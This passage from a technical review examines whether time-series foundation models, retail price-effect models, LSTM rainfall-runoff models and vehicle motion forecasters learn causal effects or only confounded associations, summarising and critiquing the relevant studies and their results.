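Bai used linear probes, which are simple regressions trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations, to test whether the models represent an effect internally without using it in their forecasts. A probe on Chronos-2's activations classified contexts as randomized or confounded with 96% accuracy. Other probes predicted the true effect β with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.80 in randomized contexts and 0.71 in confounded ones. For TiRex-2, the corresponding figures were 94%, 0.90 and 0.86. Bai concludes that both models carry the information needed for a causal answer but do not use it in their forecasts.

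The result for β is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe that read only the confounded slope would still reach an R² of around 0.9. In these tests β ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, while the confounding always pushed the association upward by a fairly similar amount. By Bai's formula, the variance of β was about 0.56 and that of the confounding term only 0.03. To show that the models represent the effect separately from the association, the probes would also have to predict the confounding term. They could not predict it at all for Chronos-2, and they reached an R² of 0.15 for TiRex-2.

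There is stronger evidence that the models register whether X was randomized, though a few simple statistics of the context also reveal this. Bai therefore describes the networks as preserving the information rather than computing the effect.

### Weak responses in physical systems

Confounding is only one source of error. In *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, Won (2026) tested three of the models on simulated machines, such as a weight on a spring driven by an outside force. The recorded force was random, so nothing confounded it with the motion. Won changed the future force and compared the predicted change in motion with the true one. An error score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

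Chronos-2 predicted effects in the right direction but at only 33% to 80% of their true size, and its errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.80. On the weight and spring, its error was still 0.57 with 8,192 steps of context. A classical linear model that predicts motion from past motion and past forces had an error of 0.02 with 256 steps.

TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS scored almost exactly 1. Their standard interfaces relate the outcome only to the input at the same moment, but a push on a weight changes its position later. When Won added 32 lagged copies of the force as covariates, TimesFM-2.5's response rose to 81–108% of the true size, although its errors remained large. Its failure to respond therefore came from the interface rather than the pretrained network.

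Chronos-2's weak response may come from its pretraining. Adding random noise to the recorded motion reduced its error on the weight and spring from 0.67 to 0.36, though noise normally makes such a system harder to identify. Won considers this consistent with a mismatch between the clean records and the data Chronos-2 was trained on. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) changes the process that generates a series and reports that two models may have a different bias, a tendency to overestimate persistence.

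Bai also found that the models underestimated effects on real equipment. In a small wind tunnel, the experimenters varied the power of two fans at random and recorded the air pressure. Chronos-2 predicted 33% to 47% of the true effect of the intake fan, and TiRex-2 about 20%. In a light tunnel, Chronos-2 predicted 56% to 84% of the effect of a red lamp on a colour sensor.

The two fans' settings were independent over the whole experiment but correlated by chance within many of the short windows the models received. Least squares without the second fan's future settings followed these chance correlations closely, while the pretrained models barely responded to them. The pretrained models look unconfounded on this measure mainly because they responded so little to the fan. This weak response helped when only the second fan's past settings were available. Chronos-2's typical error was then 11.3,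 compared with 34.8 for least squares and 16.4 for predicting no effect. When the future settings were also available, least squares did better, with a typical error of 7.9 against 10.5 for Chronos-2.

A weak response can also hide confounding. If a model returned 70% of a confounded slope of 1.43, its estimate would be 1.0, the correct effect in Bai's main simulations. A prediction of the right size therefore doesn't show that a model has separated cause from association.

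### Brief training on randomized series

Bai then trained Chronos-2 further on 3,000 synthetic series from the randomized version of the simulator, using its ordinary forecasting objective. The training took five to eight minutes on a laptop and reduced the confounding gap by 78% when the past of Z was supplied and by 82% when its future was supplied. But it also raised the mean forecasting error by 47% and the median by 10% on 200 hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition.

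Most of the increase in the mean forecasting error came from forgetting the original training data. When Bai mixed in 3,000 series from a generator used to pretrain the Chronos models, the increase fell to 10% and the gaps shrank by no less than before. The final recipe also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to them. Over three training runs, this recipe reduced the gaps by 52% and 61% on average, while the mean forecasting error rose by 1.4% and the median by 2.9%.

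This meets the criterion Bai had registered, a reduction of at least 50% with forecasts worsening by at most 5%. Bai reached it after many variants had failed, and after fixing a bug that had hidden most of the worsening. All three runs met the criterion, so the result is probably not luck, but the effect on forecasting was tested only on the M4 series.

The criterion also makes the repair look more complete than it is:

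| Test of Chronos-2 | Before | Full training | Low-rank recipe | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect reported where the truth is 0 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Difference recovered in matched pairs, future of Z supplied | 75% | 48% | 61% | 100% |

The low-rank recipe removes the excess over regression but leaves almost all of the regression's own confounding bias. In the main tests, its estimate from confounded contexts fell from 1.72 to 1.46, compared with 1.42 for least squares and a true value of 1. The gap between the confounded and randomized estimates shrank partly because the randomized estimate rose from 0.75 to about 1.

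Full training reduced the false effect further but made Chronos-2 worse at the matched-pair test, where the confounder is available and the model only has to use it. So a smaller false effect doesn't necessarily mean better adjustment for the confounder. The choice of training systems also matters. When Bai trained only on systems in which X raised Y, the model predicted an effect of 0.24 in randomized contexts where the true effect was zero.

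The repair transferred unevenly to real equipment. After full training, Chronos-2 improved on the wind tunnel, where it predicted 63% to 73% of the fan's effect, but in the light tunnel it overestimated the lamp's effect, predicting 164% to 209% of its actual size.

Won used a similar fix, training Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on 3,000 simulated machines. Afterward, its predicted responses were 83% to 96% of their true size, and its error on the weight and spring fell to 0.17. A smaller transformer trained on the same series did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from the data rather than from Chronos-2's earlier training. Classical methods remained clearly better on three of four real machines. On one of them, an electronic circuit that vibrates faster than most of the training systems, the extra training made the forecasts worse.

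### Price effects in retail data

Planners rarely have randomized data. In *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026) studied a common business question, how a price change affects sales. They used weekly records of 60 snack crackers and 60 breakfast cereals from a Chicago supermarket chain and held out the last 16 weeks. Nobody knows what sales would have been at other prices, so they checked only whether each model predicted lower sales after a 10% price increase.

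The study compared Chronos-2 with three foundation models for tables (TabPFN, TabICLv2 and TabFM), LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and double machine learning (Double ML). Double ML uses machine learning to remove the influence of other recorded variables from prices and sales, then estimates the price effect from what remains. Here it also used instruments, which are variables that shift the price but have no other connection to sales. Forecast error is the total absolute error divided by total sales.

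| Model | Crackers, forecast error | Crackers, right direction | Cereals, forecast error | Cereals, right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.368 | 83% | 0.499 | 94% |
| TabPFN | 0.383 | 84% | 0.380 | 79% |
| TabICLv2 | 0.437 | 85% | 0.413 | 89% |
| TabFM | 0.484 | 84% | 0.494 | 87% |
| LightGBM | 0.389 | 92% | 0.367 | 84% |
| Double ML | 0.463 | 100% | 0.442 | 100% |

On crackers, Chronos-2 forecasts best but gets the direction of the price response right least often. On cereals, it forecasts worst but is second only to Double ML at getting the direction right. In these two categories, forecast accuracy is a poor guide to the price response.

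Double ML's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the method estimates one set of price effects for all products in a category. Its predictions therefore mostly share the same sign, and a fixed rule that sales fall when prices rise would also score 100%. The flexible models predict a separate response for each product, shop and week, so they have many more chances to be wrong.

The table also does not show that confounding caused the wrong directions. Hong and colleagues suggest that retailers may offer deeper discounts when they expect strong demand. That would make low prices look more effective than they are, which would exaggerate the fall in sales after a price increase rather than reverse it. A reversal would require retailers to charge more when demand is high, or an unrelated modelling error.

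### Why more sales data did not help

To measure the size of the errors, Hong and colleagues turned to a simulated market with 40 facial-tissue products in 731 shops. It comes in two versions that share all their random draws. In one, discounts deepen when an unrecorded demand shock ξ is high, and in the other they don't depend on it. A simplified version of the confounded market is

log sales = β log price + ξ + noise

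log price = −δξ + other variation

where β is the true price effect and δ is the strength of the retailer's response to demand. A forecaster that fits these data learns the slope

β − δ Var(ξ) / Var(log price)

Suppose that β = −2, δ = 0.5 and both variances are 1. The learned slope is then −2.5, which overstates how much a price increase reduces sales. The formula doesn't depend on the number of observations, so more records of the same pricing behaviour improve the model's forecasts by bringing its slope closer to −2.5 rather than to the true effect of −2.

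The simulation results were consistent with this. More data generally reduced forecast errors in both markets. It also generally reduced the errors in predicted price responses in the unconfounded market, but in the confounded market those errors stayed flat or grew for every model without instruments.

Confounding harmed some models more than others, however. In the confounded market, TabPFN's error in the price response was 65% of the error from predicting no change, compared with 31% in the unconfounded market. For Chronos-2, the figure was 58% in both, so its errors must come largely from something other than confounding, possibly the weak responses that Won observed.

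CCPFN, a foundation model pretrained specifically to predict the effects of interventions, did no better overall than the ordinary forecasters. In its training data, the inputs include every common cause of the treatment and the outcome, but here the demand shock affects both price and sales and is hidden from the model.

### Two ways to supply instruments

Two instruments in the simulated market change the price for reasons unrelated to demand. One is the product's cost when the shop last set its regular price, and the other is a random number that sets the size of each promotional discount. Hong and colleagues gave the instruments to the models in two forms.

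In one version, the researchers added the instruments as ordinary input columns. In the other, they first predicted the price from the instruments and other recorded variables, then gave the models only the residual, the part of the price this prediction missed. The residual contains the retailer's response to hidden demand, so it can stand in for the missing confounder. When they changed the price in a query, they left the residual unchanged.

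The simplified market shows why it matters whether a model receives the raw instrument or the residual. Suppose that the instrument accounts for half of the variance of the log price, and that the other values are as before. A model that receives the raw instrument in effect compares weeks with the same instrument value. This removes the half of the price variation that causes no bias and leaves the half that contains the response to demand. The variance in the formula falls from 1 to 0.5, and the learned slope moves from −2.5 to −3. A model that receives the residual compares weeks with the same residual, so the remaining price differences come only from the instrument and the learned slope is the correct −2.

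The table shows the errors in predicted price responses. Double ML, which uses the instruments directly, had an error of 0.046 in the confounded market, compared with 0.144 for predicting no change.

| Model | No instruments | Residuals | Raw instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.153 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.179 |
| TabPFN | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.193 |
| TabFM | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.123 |
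| CCPFN | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.088 |

Residuals brought TabPFN and TabICLv2 close to Double ML but made little difference to Chronos-2. Raw instruments worsened every model's estimate of the price effect and left three models less accurate than predicting no change. But they improved the sales forecasts of LightGBM and all the tabular models, because the instruments and the price together provide more information about hidden demand than the price alone. An analyst who chose inputs by forecast error would therefore prefer raw instruments to none and get a worse estimate of the price effect.

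### A model trained on interventions from the start

Fine-tuning and instruments are both ways to correct a model originally trained without labelled interventions. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) instead introduces CausalTimePrior, which generates training data that includes interventions from the start. It draws random structural causal models with three to ten variables and delays of up to three steps, and simulates each one with and without an intervention. Each intervention holds a variable at a constant value, shifts it, or moves it along a set path.

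As a first test, they trained a small recurrent network on 100,000 of these systems. Given the observational series and a description of the intervention, the network has to predict the value of a specified variable at a specified time, either at the intervention or later. Training took 11 minutes on an ordinary processor.

On new systems, the network's typical error was 176.4, about the same as that of a linear regression that Thumm and Chen fitted separately to each dataset. But it got the direction of the effect right in only 70.4% of cases, compared with 93.7% for the regression and 60.4% for a baseline that always predicts the mean. On systems larger and denser than was typical in its training, that accuracy fell to 62.7%.

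When asked about the variable that an intervention changed, the network had a mean squared error 1.41 times the variance of the true values, so always predicting their average would have been more accurate. Many of these questions should have been easy, since the description of an intervention that holds a variable at a constant value includes the answer. Thumm and Chen see signs of causal understanding in the average predictions, which were 95% of the average true value for the changed variable but only 46% for variables that the intervention could not affect. However, the 95% is misleading because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and the 46% reflects a mistake because variables that an intervention does not affect keep their usual values.

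A control experiment gives better evidence that the network uses the description. When Thumm and Chen shuffled the intervention targets, the network's average prediction for the intervened variable changed by 33%, compared with 13% for variables the intervention could not affect.

The generator's noise terms are also independent across variables and over time, so no hidden common cause links the recorded series. Hidden common causes misled the forecasters in Bai's simulations and the retail study. A larger network trained on these data might estimate effects much more accurately, but its training data would still contain no cases like that of a retailer who sets prices in response to unrecorded demand.

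## LSTM river-flow models under a warmer climate

To estimate how much water a warmer climate would leave in a river, a hydrologist can take a model that reproduces the river's past flow very well and run it on weather records with the temperatures raised. The estimate is reliable only if the model has separated the effect of temperature from the effects of whatever else accompanies warm weather.

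### From weather records to streamflow

A rainfall–runoff model predicts a river's flow from the weather over its basin, the land that drains into it. Process-based models represent stores of water, such as snow, soil and groundwater, and use equations to calculate how water moves between them. Hydrologists usually fit these models' parameters separately for each basin.

An LSTM has no such equations. It typically reads the past 365 days of weather and fixed basin properties such as area, slope and soil, then predicts the flow on the last day. Its memory can replace the stores, so January snow can raise the predicted flow in April. One network usually learns from many basins at once, which lets it predict flow in rivers without gauges.

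Hydrologists adopted LSTMs because they are more accurate than process-based models. A common measure of accuracy is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the river's average flow. *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies* (Martel, Brissette and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 148 basins in northeastern North America. The best LSTM had a median NSE of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the best of four process-based models.

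The advantage is larger for rivers without gauges. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) predicted flow in each of 918 Central European basins using models not fitted to that basin's flow records. The LSTM's median NSE was 0.79, compared with 0.56 for HBV, a widely used process-based model, with parameters taken from similar basins. Even when they fitted HBV to each basin's own records, it reached only 0.66.

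### Adding four degrees to the record

If precipitation stays the same and the air warms, more water should evaporate and less should reach the river. Basins with glaciers are an exception, because melting ice can increase the flow for a time.

In 2022, Sungwook Wi and Scott Steinschneider tested whether LSTMs correctly predict the direction in which runoff changes as the climate warms. They trained one on 15 basins in California, then raised the recorded temperatures by one to four degrees Celsius and left precipitation unchanged. Three process-based models predicted less runoff with every degree of warming in all 15 basins. The LSTM had forecast past flows more accurately than any of them on average, but in six basins its predicted runoff increased with at least one step of warming. A network trained on 531 basins across the United States made this apparent mistake in only 27, and 17 of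 those contain some permanent snow or ice.

Their next study, Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, examined the size of the change. It relies on potential evapotranspiration (PET), the amount of water that would evaporate from soil and plants if water were never scarce. Two common formulas are, apart from constant factors:

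Hamon: PET = daylight hours × e(T) / (T + 273.2)

Priestley–Taylor: PET = net radiation × Δ(T) / (Δ(T) + γ)

Here T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, e(T) is the pressure of water vapour in saturated air, Δ(T) is the rate at which that pressure rises with temperature, and γ is nearly constant. Hamon's formula uses temperature as its only weather input, while Priestley–Taylor also uses net radiation, the energy available for evaporation. With suitable constants, the two give very similar averages in the present climate. But if a 10 °C day becomes four degrees warmer with the same net radiation, Hamon's estimate rises by 28% and Priestley–Taylor's by only 10%. Earlier research had found that temperature-based formulas exaggerate drying under climate change, so a realistic flow model should predict a smaller loss of flow when given the Priestley–Taylor values.

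Wi and Steinschneider used 212 basins around the Great Lakes and trained each model twice, once with each PET formula. The LSTM's daily inputs were precipitation, minimum and maximum temperature, sunlight, humidity, air pressure, two wind components, and PET. They then added four degrees to every temperature, recalculated PET, and kept the other weather inputs at their recorded values.

The three process-based models predicted a median loss of 17% to 25% of average flow with Hamon's formula, but only 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor. The LSTM predicted a loss of 20% with Priestley–Taylor and almost the same with Hamon. It had therefore barely used the difference between the two PET series and had responded to temperature itself. The national network, whose inputs include sunlight and humidity but not PET, predicted a loss of about 25% for basins in the same region.

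The process-based models make the same mistake when Hamon's formula supplies their PET. Similarly, Ley, Bormann and Casper (2025) found that the Haude evaporation formula works in Germany's Ems basin in the present climate, but they consider it questionable for projections. Like a network, a formula fitted to past weather can rely on an association that isn't causal.

### Temperature as a stand-in for sunlight

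Wi and Steinschneider attribute the excessive losses to confounding. Sunlight both warms the air and supplies the energy for evaporation, so temperature is more strongly correlated with evaporation than its own effect would explain. In the national data, daily temperature and sunlight at the same site have a median correlation of 0.85.

A comparison of all pairs of basins whose average precipitation differed by less than 1% shows what the national network could have learned from differences between places. Where one basin was four degrees warmer than the other, it had about 20% less flow and 20% more PET, but it also received 9% more sunlight. Warming each basin by four degrees while holding sunlight constant raised Priestley–Taylor PET by a median of only 11.5%, so roughly half of the extra evaporative demand in warmer basins comes with the extra sunlight. If flow fell in proportion to PET,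 warming alone would reduce it by 11% or 12%. The network predicted a 25% reduction, which is much closer to the full difference between warm and cool basins.

Both networks receive the confounder, sunlight, as an input. Its correlation with daily temperature is 0.85, so it accounts for 72% of the variance in temperature, and a network could in principle learn temperature's separate effect from the remaining 28%. But evaporation reduces a river's flow over weeks and months, and temperature and sunlight are more closely correlated over the seasons than from day to day. The records may therefore contain little usable information about warm months with ordinary sunlight. A network can forecast past flows well almost regardless of how it divides the effect on flow between temperature and sunlight.

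Wi and Steinschneider offer this only as a possible explanation. Raising sunlight alone, or retraining the network on data in which sunlight and temperature vary separately, would have tested it more directly, but they did neither. They also note that adding four degrees without changing humidity or sunlight creates combinations of inputs that are rare or absent in the training data, so some of the error may come from extrapolation. But extrapolation alone would not explain why the national network's loss is so close to the difference between warm and cool basins.

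This kind of substitution may even make a model respond to an input in the wrong direction. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* measures how trained LSTMs respond to brief changes in each input. In snowy regions, their predicted meltwater flow increases with PET, even though evaporation removes water. This is probably because PET rises in spring, when the snow melts.

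### Limits on where the water can go

An obvious remedy is to build some physics into the network. In a mass-conserving LSTM, the memory holds amounts of water. Precipitation adds to it, and each day the network keeps some of the water in memory, sends some to the river and sends the rest to a "trash cell" for water that leaves the basin in other ways. The predicted flow therefore cannot exceed the water that has entered.

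In the Great Lakes test, the mass-conserving network still responded similarly to the two PET series, because it can send any amount of water to the trash cell whenever that improves its predictions. Wi and Steinschneider therefore limited the water the trash cell can receive each day to that day's PET, with any excess returned to the river. With this limit, the network's predicted losses under both formulas were close to those of the process-based models, and it still predicted past flows about as accurately as the other LSTMs.

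They also compared the trash cell with GLEAM, a dataset that estimates actual evaporation partly from satellite measurements. The two matched much better with the limit than without it. But GLEAM starts from Priestley–Taylor PET, the same formula that set the limit in this comparison, so some of the agreement comes from the shared formula.

The limit works because hydrologists supplied the causal knowledge. If they supply Hamon's PET instead, the constrained network predicts the exaggerated loss too. The limit also assumes that water leaves a basin only through the river or by evaporation. That assumption fails where people divert water or where much of it flows underground to another basin.

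In their 2022 study, the researchers gave the California LSTM evaporation estimates from one of three process-based models as an extra input. The increases in runoff disappeared with one model's estimates and became more frequent with the other two. Training the network to predict both evaporation and flow did not remove the increases, even though it learned to predict evaporation very accurately.

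### Warmer basins as a substitute for a warmer future

Martel and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary LSTMs. They argue that a network trained on basins in many climates can learn from rivers in the southern United States today how a northern river might behave after decades of warming. They trained one LSTM on their 148 northeastern basins, where average annual temperatures range from 0.5 to 11.1 °C, and another on those plus 1,000 others, where they range from 9.1 to 21.8 °C. The second LSTM should therefore be able to interpolate where a model fitted to a single northern basin has to extrapolate.

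The extra basins raised the median NSE on the northeastern rivers from 0.71 to 0.76. Martel and colleagues then ran all their models with three and six degrees of warming, with 20% more and 20% less precipitation, and with projections from 22 climate models. Over the year, the larger LSTM was less sensitive to warming than the four process-based models, though it predicted much larger flow losses in autumn. Martel and colleagues suggest that traditional models may overestimate future changes in flow.

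This is compatible with the Great Lakes results. All four process-based models in the comparison calculate PET with temperature as the only weather input, the approach that exaggerated losses around the Great Lakes. An LSTM can therefore predict a smaller loss than these models and still overestimate it. The LSTMs also received only temperature, rain and snow as weather inputs, so they had no direct way to separate the effects of warmth and sunlight.

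Martel and colleagues also tested the models with 20% more precipitation. The larger LSTM's predicted flow rose by a median of 31%, or 1.55% for each 1% of extra precipitation, compared with 1.65% to 1.77% for the three best process-based models. Published estimates for 20 rivers in the region are mostly below 1.5%, so the LSTM is closer to them than those three models are. But the simplest and least accurate process-based model did equally well, and the test concerned precipitation, not temperature.

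For their other test, they matched each northeastern basin, under each climate model, with the ten of the 1,000 additional basins whose current temperature and precipitation were closest to its projected climate. They then compared each flow model's projected flow with the average recorded flow of those ten. The larger LSTM came closest, by a small but statistically significant margin.

The larger LSTM had an advantage because it had trained on the basins that served as analogues. The smaller LSTM came second without training on them, which is better evidence for the approach. The more serious problem is that the analogues match the future in temperature and precipitation but not necessarily in sunlight. If a basin that is warm today is also sunnier, its flow reflects both effects. A network that does not separate them would match the analogues well and still overestimate the effect of warming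 alone.

In the Great Lakes study, the national network's more diverse training basins corrected some errors but not others. Besides daily weather, the networks receive long-term properties such as a basin's average temperature and aridity. When Wi and Steinschneider also adjusted these properties for the warmer climate, the three Great Lakes networks predicted implausible increases in flow for 15% to 40% of basins, while the national network's predictions remained stable. Its predictions of earlier snowmelt were also closer to those of the process-based models. It still overestimated the loss of water, because the extra basins widened the range of temperatures but left temperature correlated with sunlight. Adding basins that are warm but cloudy, or cool but sunny, would do more to weaken that correlation.

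Training on more basins does not always improve even the predicted direction of the response. According to Bohl and colleagues, Reichert and colleagues found in 2024 that the predicted direction could change with the training set and the network's settings, and that adding basins did not make the predictions more realistic.

### A test on warming that has already happened

Bohl and colleagues used warming that has already occurred instead of artificial weather. They trained their models on records from 1960 to 1990 and tested them on 2000 to 2023, when the basins were a median of 1.4 °C warmer. They also examined the five warmest years in each basin, which were 2.0 °C warmer. They tested the LSTM, HBV, and a hybrid in which an LSTM sets HBV's parameters and HBV's equations calculate the flow. The table shows medians over the basins, with HBV again using borrowed parameters.

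| | NSE, 1960–1990 | NSE, 2000–2023 | Change in mean flow, 2000–2023 | Change in mean flow, five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | – | – | −4.6% | −9.4% |
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.75 | −8.5% | −12.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | −7.6% | −10.1% |
| HBV | 0.56 | 0.54 | −5.0% | −7.4% |

The LSTM's accuracy fell the most, but it was still the most accurate model by this measure. It also exaggerated the decline in flow, as the artificial warming tests would suggest. Bohl and colleagues conclude that the hybrid best balances accuracy and robustness. However, the hybrid predicted the change in flow clearly better than the LSTM only in the warmest years. For 2000 to 2023 as a whole, it predicted a change of −7.6%, which is nearly as far from the observed change as the LSTM's −8.5%.

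Precipitation and other conditions changed along with temperature, so this experiment measures accuracy under a real shift but does not isolate the effect of warming. A model could pass it by using temperature as a proxy for sunlight, as long as the two kept changing together.

Explicit physics also has drawbacks. In basins where more than 30% of precipitation falls as snow, all three models lost similar amounts of accuracy, and the LSTM remained the most accurate. In the later period, it underestimated average flow in these basins by 7%, compared with 14% for the hybrid and 24% for HBV. The models with explicit snow equations simulated too little snowpack. One possible reason is that precipitation gauges miss some falling snow, which an LSTM can learn to compensate for but a model that strictly conserves the recorded water cannot.

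### Inputs chosen by causal reasoning

The river studies gave networks whatever weather data improved their forecasts, then examined how the networks responded. In *Causal deep learning models for studying the Earth system*, Tesch, Kollet and Garcke (2023) instead chose inputs to answer one causal question, whether wetter soil increases or decreases rainfall a few hours later. Wet soil adds moisture to the air, but it also changes air temperature and local winds, so theory alone does not settle the direction of the effect.

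Their method relies on an adjustment set, a set of other inputs that blocks every non-causal path between soil moisture and later rain but leaves the causal paths open. One non-causal path runs through earlier rain, which wetted the soil and came from a weather system that was still bringing more. Evaporation after the soil becomes wetter is part of the causal effect, so including it as an input would hide what the researchers want to measure. If the inputs meet both conditions, an ideal forecaster's response to soil moisture equals the effect of intervening on soil moisture.

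The direct causes of soil moisture always form such a set. They include soil moisture an hour earlier, recent rain, recent evaporation and properties of the land. Tesch and colleagues left out the earlier soil moisture and the recent evaporation. Soil moisture changes so little in an hour that a network could hardly separate its current value from the previous one, much as the river models had difficulty separating temperature from sunlight. Leaving these inputs out opens non-causal paths through the air, which the earlier soil moisture has already affected. The researchers added the current temperature, humidity and wind near the ground to block these paths.

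Researchers trained a CNN on hourly summer data for Europe from ERA5, which combines observations with a weather model's simulations. The network uses maps of 12 variables to predict rainfall between three and four hours later. To estimate how soil moisture affects rainfall, they averaged the gradient of the prediction with respect to soil moisture over two test years and ten trained networks. Wetter soil increased rain at the same location but reduced it in the surrounding region as a whole. A linear correlation between local soil moisture and regional rain gave a different sign and a different spatial pattern.

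The network's forecasts had a large mean squared error, equal to 60% of the variance of rainfall in the training data, but that does not invalidate the estimate. Tesch and colleagues give the example Y = X + 1000C, where C is independent of X. A network given only X predicts Y very poorly but can still learn the effect of X exactly.

To check the estimate, the researchers retrained the network after swapping soil moisture between years, which preserves its links with season and terrain but removes its link with the day's weather. The original effects differed significantly from these results at many locations. The original effects also stayed similar when the researchers trained on different months, different periods or only one half of the map. However, the method found a weak but statistically significant regional effect at most points in the ocean, which is clearly an artefact because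 the soil-moisture input never varies there.

These checks cannot detect a confounder that behaves the same way in every month and region. The causal graph is an assumption, and the inputs describe only the air near the ground. Suppose a weather system brought rain two hours ago and will bring more in three hours. The soil is wet from the earlier rain, but the past hour's rainfall and the conditions near the ground may not reveal the moisture still higher up. The weather system would then remain an uncontrolled confounder and could make wet soil appear to cause local rain.

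A direct test would be to change the soil moisture in a weather model and run the model forward. Tesch and colleagues calculate that doing this for every location and hour in their test data would require simulating more than 10,000 years of weather. A small random sample of locations and hours would be enough to check the average sign of the effect, at least within the weather model.

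## Vehicle motion forecasters and road users who do not affect the driver

The road users who affect a driver can change from one second to the next. A cyclist who makes the driver slow down may be irrelevant a moment later. A network that forecasts a vehicle's path therefore has to work out in each new scene which surrounding road users matter. Researchers test whether it does this by deleting some of them from the recorded data and running the trained network again.

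### Forecasting one path among many

A motion forecaster receives the recent positions of everyone near a target vehicle, usually with a map, and predicts the target's path over the next few seconds. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes the structure most of these networks share. Each road user, or agent, is a node in a graph, and its track is a time series. The network summarizes each track, combines the summaries of the target's neighbours, and turns the result into a forecast. Deleting an agent removes its connection to the target.

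Hidden common causes can make the result misleading, as they can in the clamping tests on small forecasters. For example, a closed lane can make many drivers do the same thing. Makansi and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

In tests, some motion forecasting networks barely used other agents. On a standard driving dataset, Trajectron++, which encodes tracks with LSTMs, had the same average error with and without the target's neighbours. Results were similar on two pedestrian and campus datasets, and a random agent inserted into the scene contributed about as much as a real neighbour. In basketball, where players constantly react to one another, removing the other players raised the error by 36%. The network could therefore learn interactions, but in the driving, pedestrian and campus scenes it needed almost nothing beyond the target's own past motion.

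### The Causal Agents benchmark

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) looked for the opposite failure, a forecast that depends on road users whom the driver would ignore. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of scenes recorded by self-driving cars. For each scene, five people watched a 20-second recording and marked every agent (car, cyclist or pedestrian) whose presence could influence a human driver in the recording car's place. An agent was labelled causal if at least one person marked it, and labellers were told to include doubtful cases. Even so, only 13% of the agents in an average scene were labelled causal. These agents were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all agents.

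The researchers then deleted all the other agents, kept the car's recorded path as the correct answer, and retested three networks without retraining them. The networks were MultiPath++, which uses LSTMs, and two transformers, SceneTransformer and Wayformer.

Each network proposes six possible paths. The error measure, minADE (minimum average displacement error), is the smallest of the six average distances between a proposed path and the recorded one. This avoids penalizing a network for also proposing a right turn when the driver went straight.

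Averaging minADE over all scenes can hide large changes. If a deletion raises the error from 0.4 to 0.6 metres in one scene and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 in another, the average stays at 0.4. Roelofs and colleagues therefore took the absolute change in each scene, averaged those changes, and divided the result by the original error, which gives 50% in this example.

In the results table, the versions marked "all" learned to predict the paths of both the recording car and other agents, and the joint version predicts all the paths together.

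| Network | Error before, metres | Error without non-causal agents, metres | Per-scene change, non-causal deleted | Per-scene change, equal number of non-causal deleted | Per-scene change, causal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 37.5% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 26.8% | 9.3% | 27.1% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 25.7% | 10.6% | 31.1% |
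| MultiPath++, all | 0.900 | 0.945 | 25.1% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| SceneTransformer, all | 0.305 | 0.328 | 26.6% | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| SceneTransformer, all, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | 34.5% | 10.3% | 42.0% |

Deleting the non-causal agents, which should not affect the driver, changed the error by 25% to 38%, almost as much as deleting the causal ones. But an average scene contains nearly seven times as many non-causal agents as causal ones. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones, the change fell to between 8% and 16%. For the same number of agents, the networks responded nearly three times as strongly to the causal ones, so they had learned something about which agents affect the driver.

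In most scenes the error changed by less than 0.1 metres. In a long tail of scenes it changed by more than a metre, and in a few by as much as eight. In one scene, the forecast no longer included the right turn that the driver made. In another, some of the predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road.

### Why deleting a cause can improve the score

Deleting causal agents reduced MultiPath++'s error in 42.7% of scenes. Much of this may be chance, although Roelofs and colleagues call it counter-intuitive. Any disturbance moves the proposed paths a little, and some of those movements bring the best path closer to the recorded one. If the movements had no preferred direction, about half the scenes would improve. The share of scenes that improved was 49.6% for the equal-number deletion and 51.0% when the researchers deleted only stationary agents, such as parked cars.

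The recorded path is also the wrong standard once a causal agent has been removed from the scene. Suppose a driver braked for a pedestrian. Without the pedestrian, the driver would have continued, but a forecast that correctly predicts this gets a worse score than one that still predicts braking. The test can therefore show that a network responds to causal agents, but not whether it responds correctly.

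Removing non-causal agents raised MultiPath++'s mean error by 0.019 metres, while the mean absolute change was 0.141 metres. Averaged over all scenes, increases must therefore have contributed 0.080 metres and decreases 0.061, so they mostly cancelled out. The network depended on these agents but gained little accuracy from them on average.

### When a non-cause is worth watching

Some dependence on non-causal agents is reasonable. Suppose roadworks missing from the map close the right-hand lane on one approach in ten, and drivers move left only when it is closed. Cars far ahead are already moving left. They do not influence the driver, who would move left even on an empty road after seeing the cones. But they are nearly conclusive evidence of a closure, so the forecaster should predict a lane change. If someone deletes those cars from the data, the best remaining estimate is a 10% chance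 of a lane change.

That forecaster would be as accurate as the data allow but would still fail the benchmark. Like the forecaster for the two rivers, it would also wrongly predict the effect of an intervention, because removing the cars from the real road would not change the driver's path.

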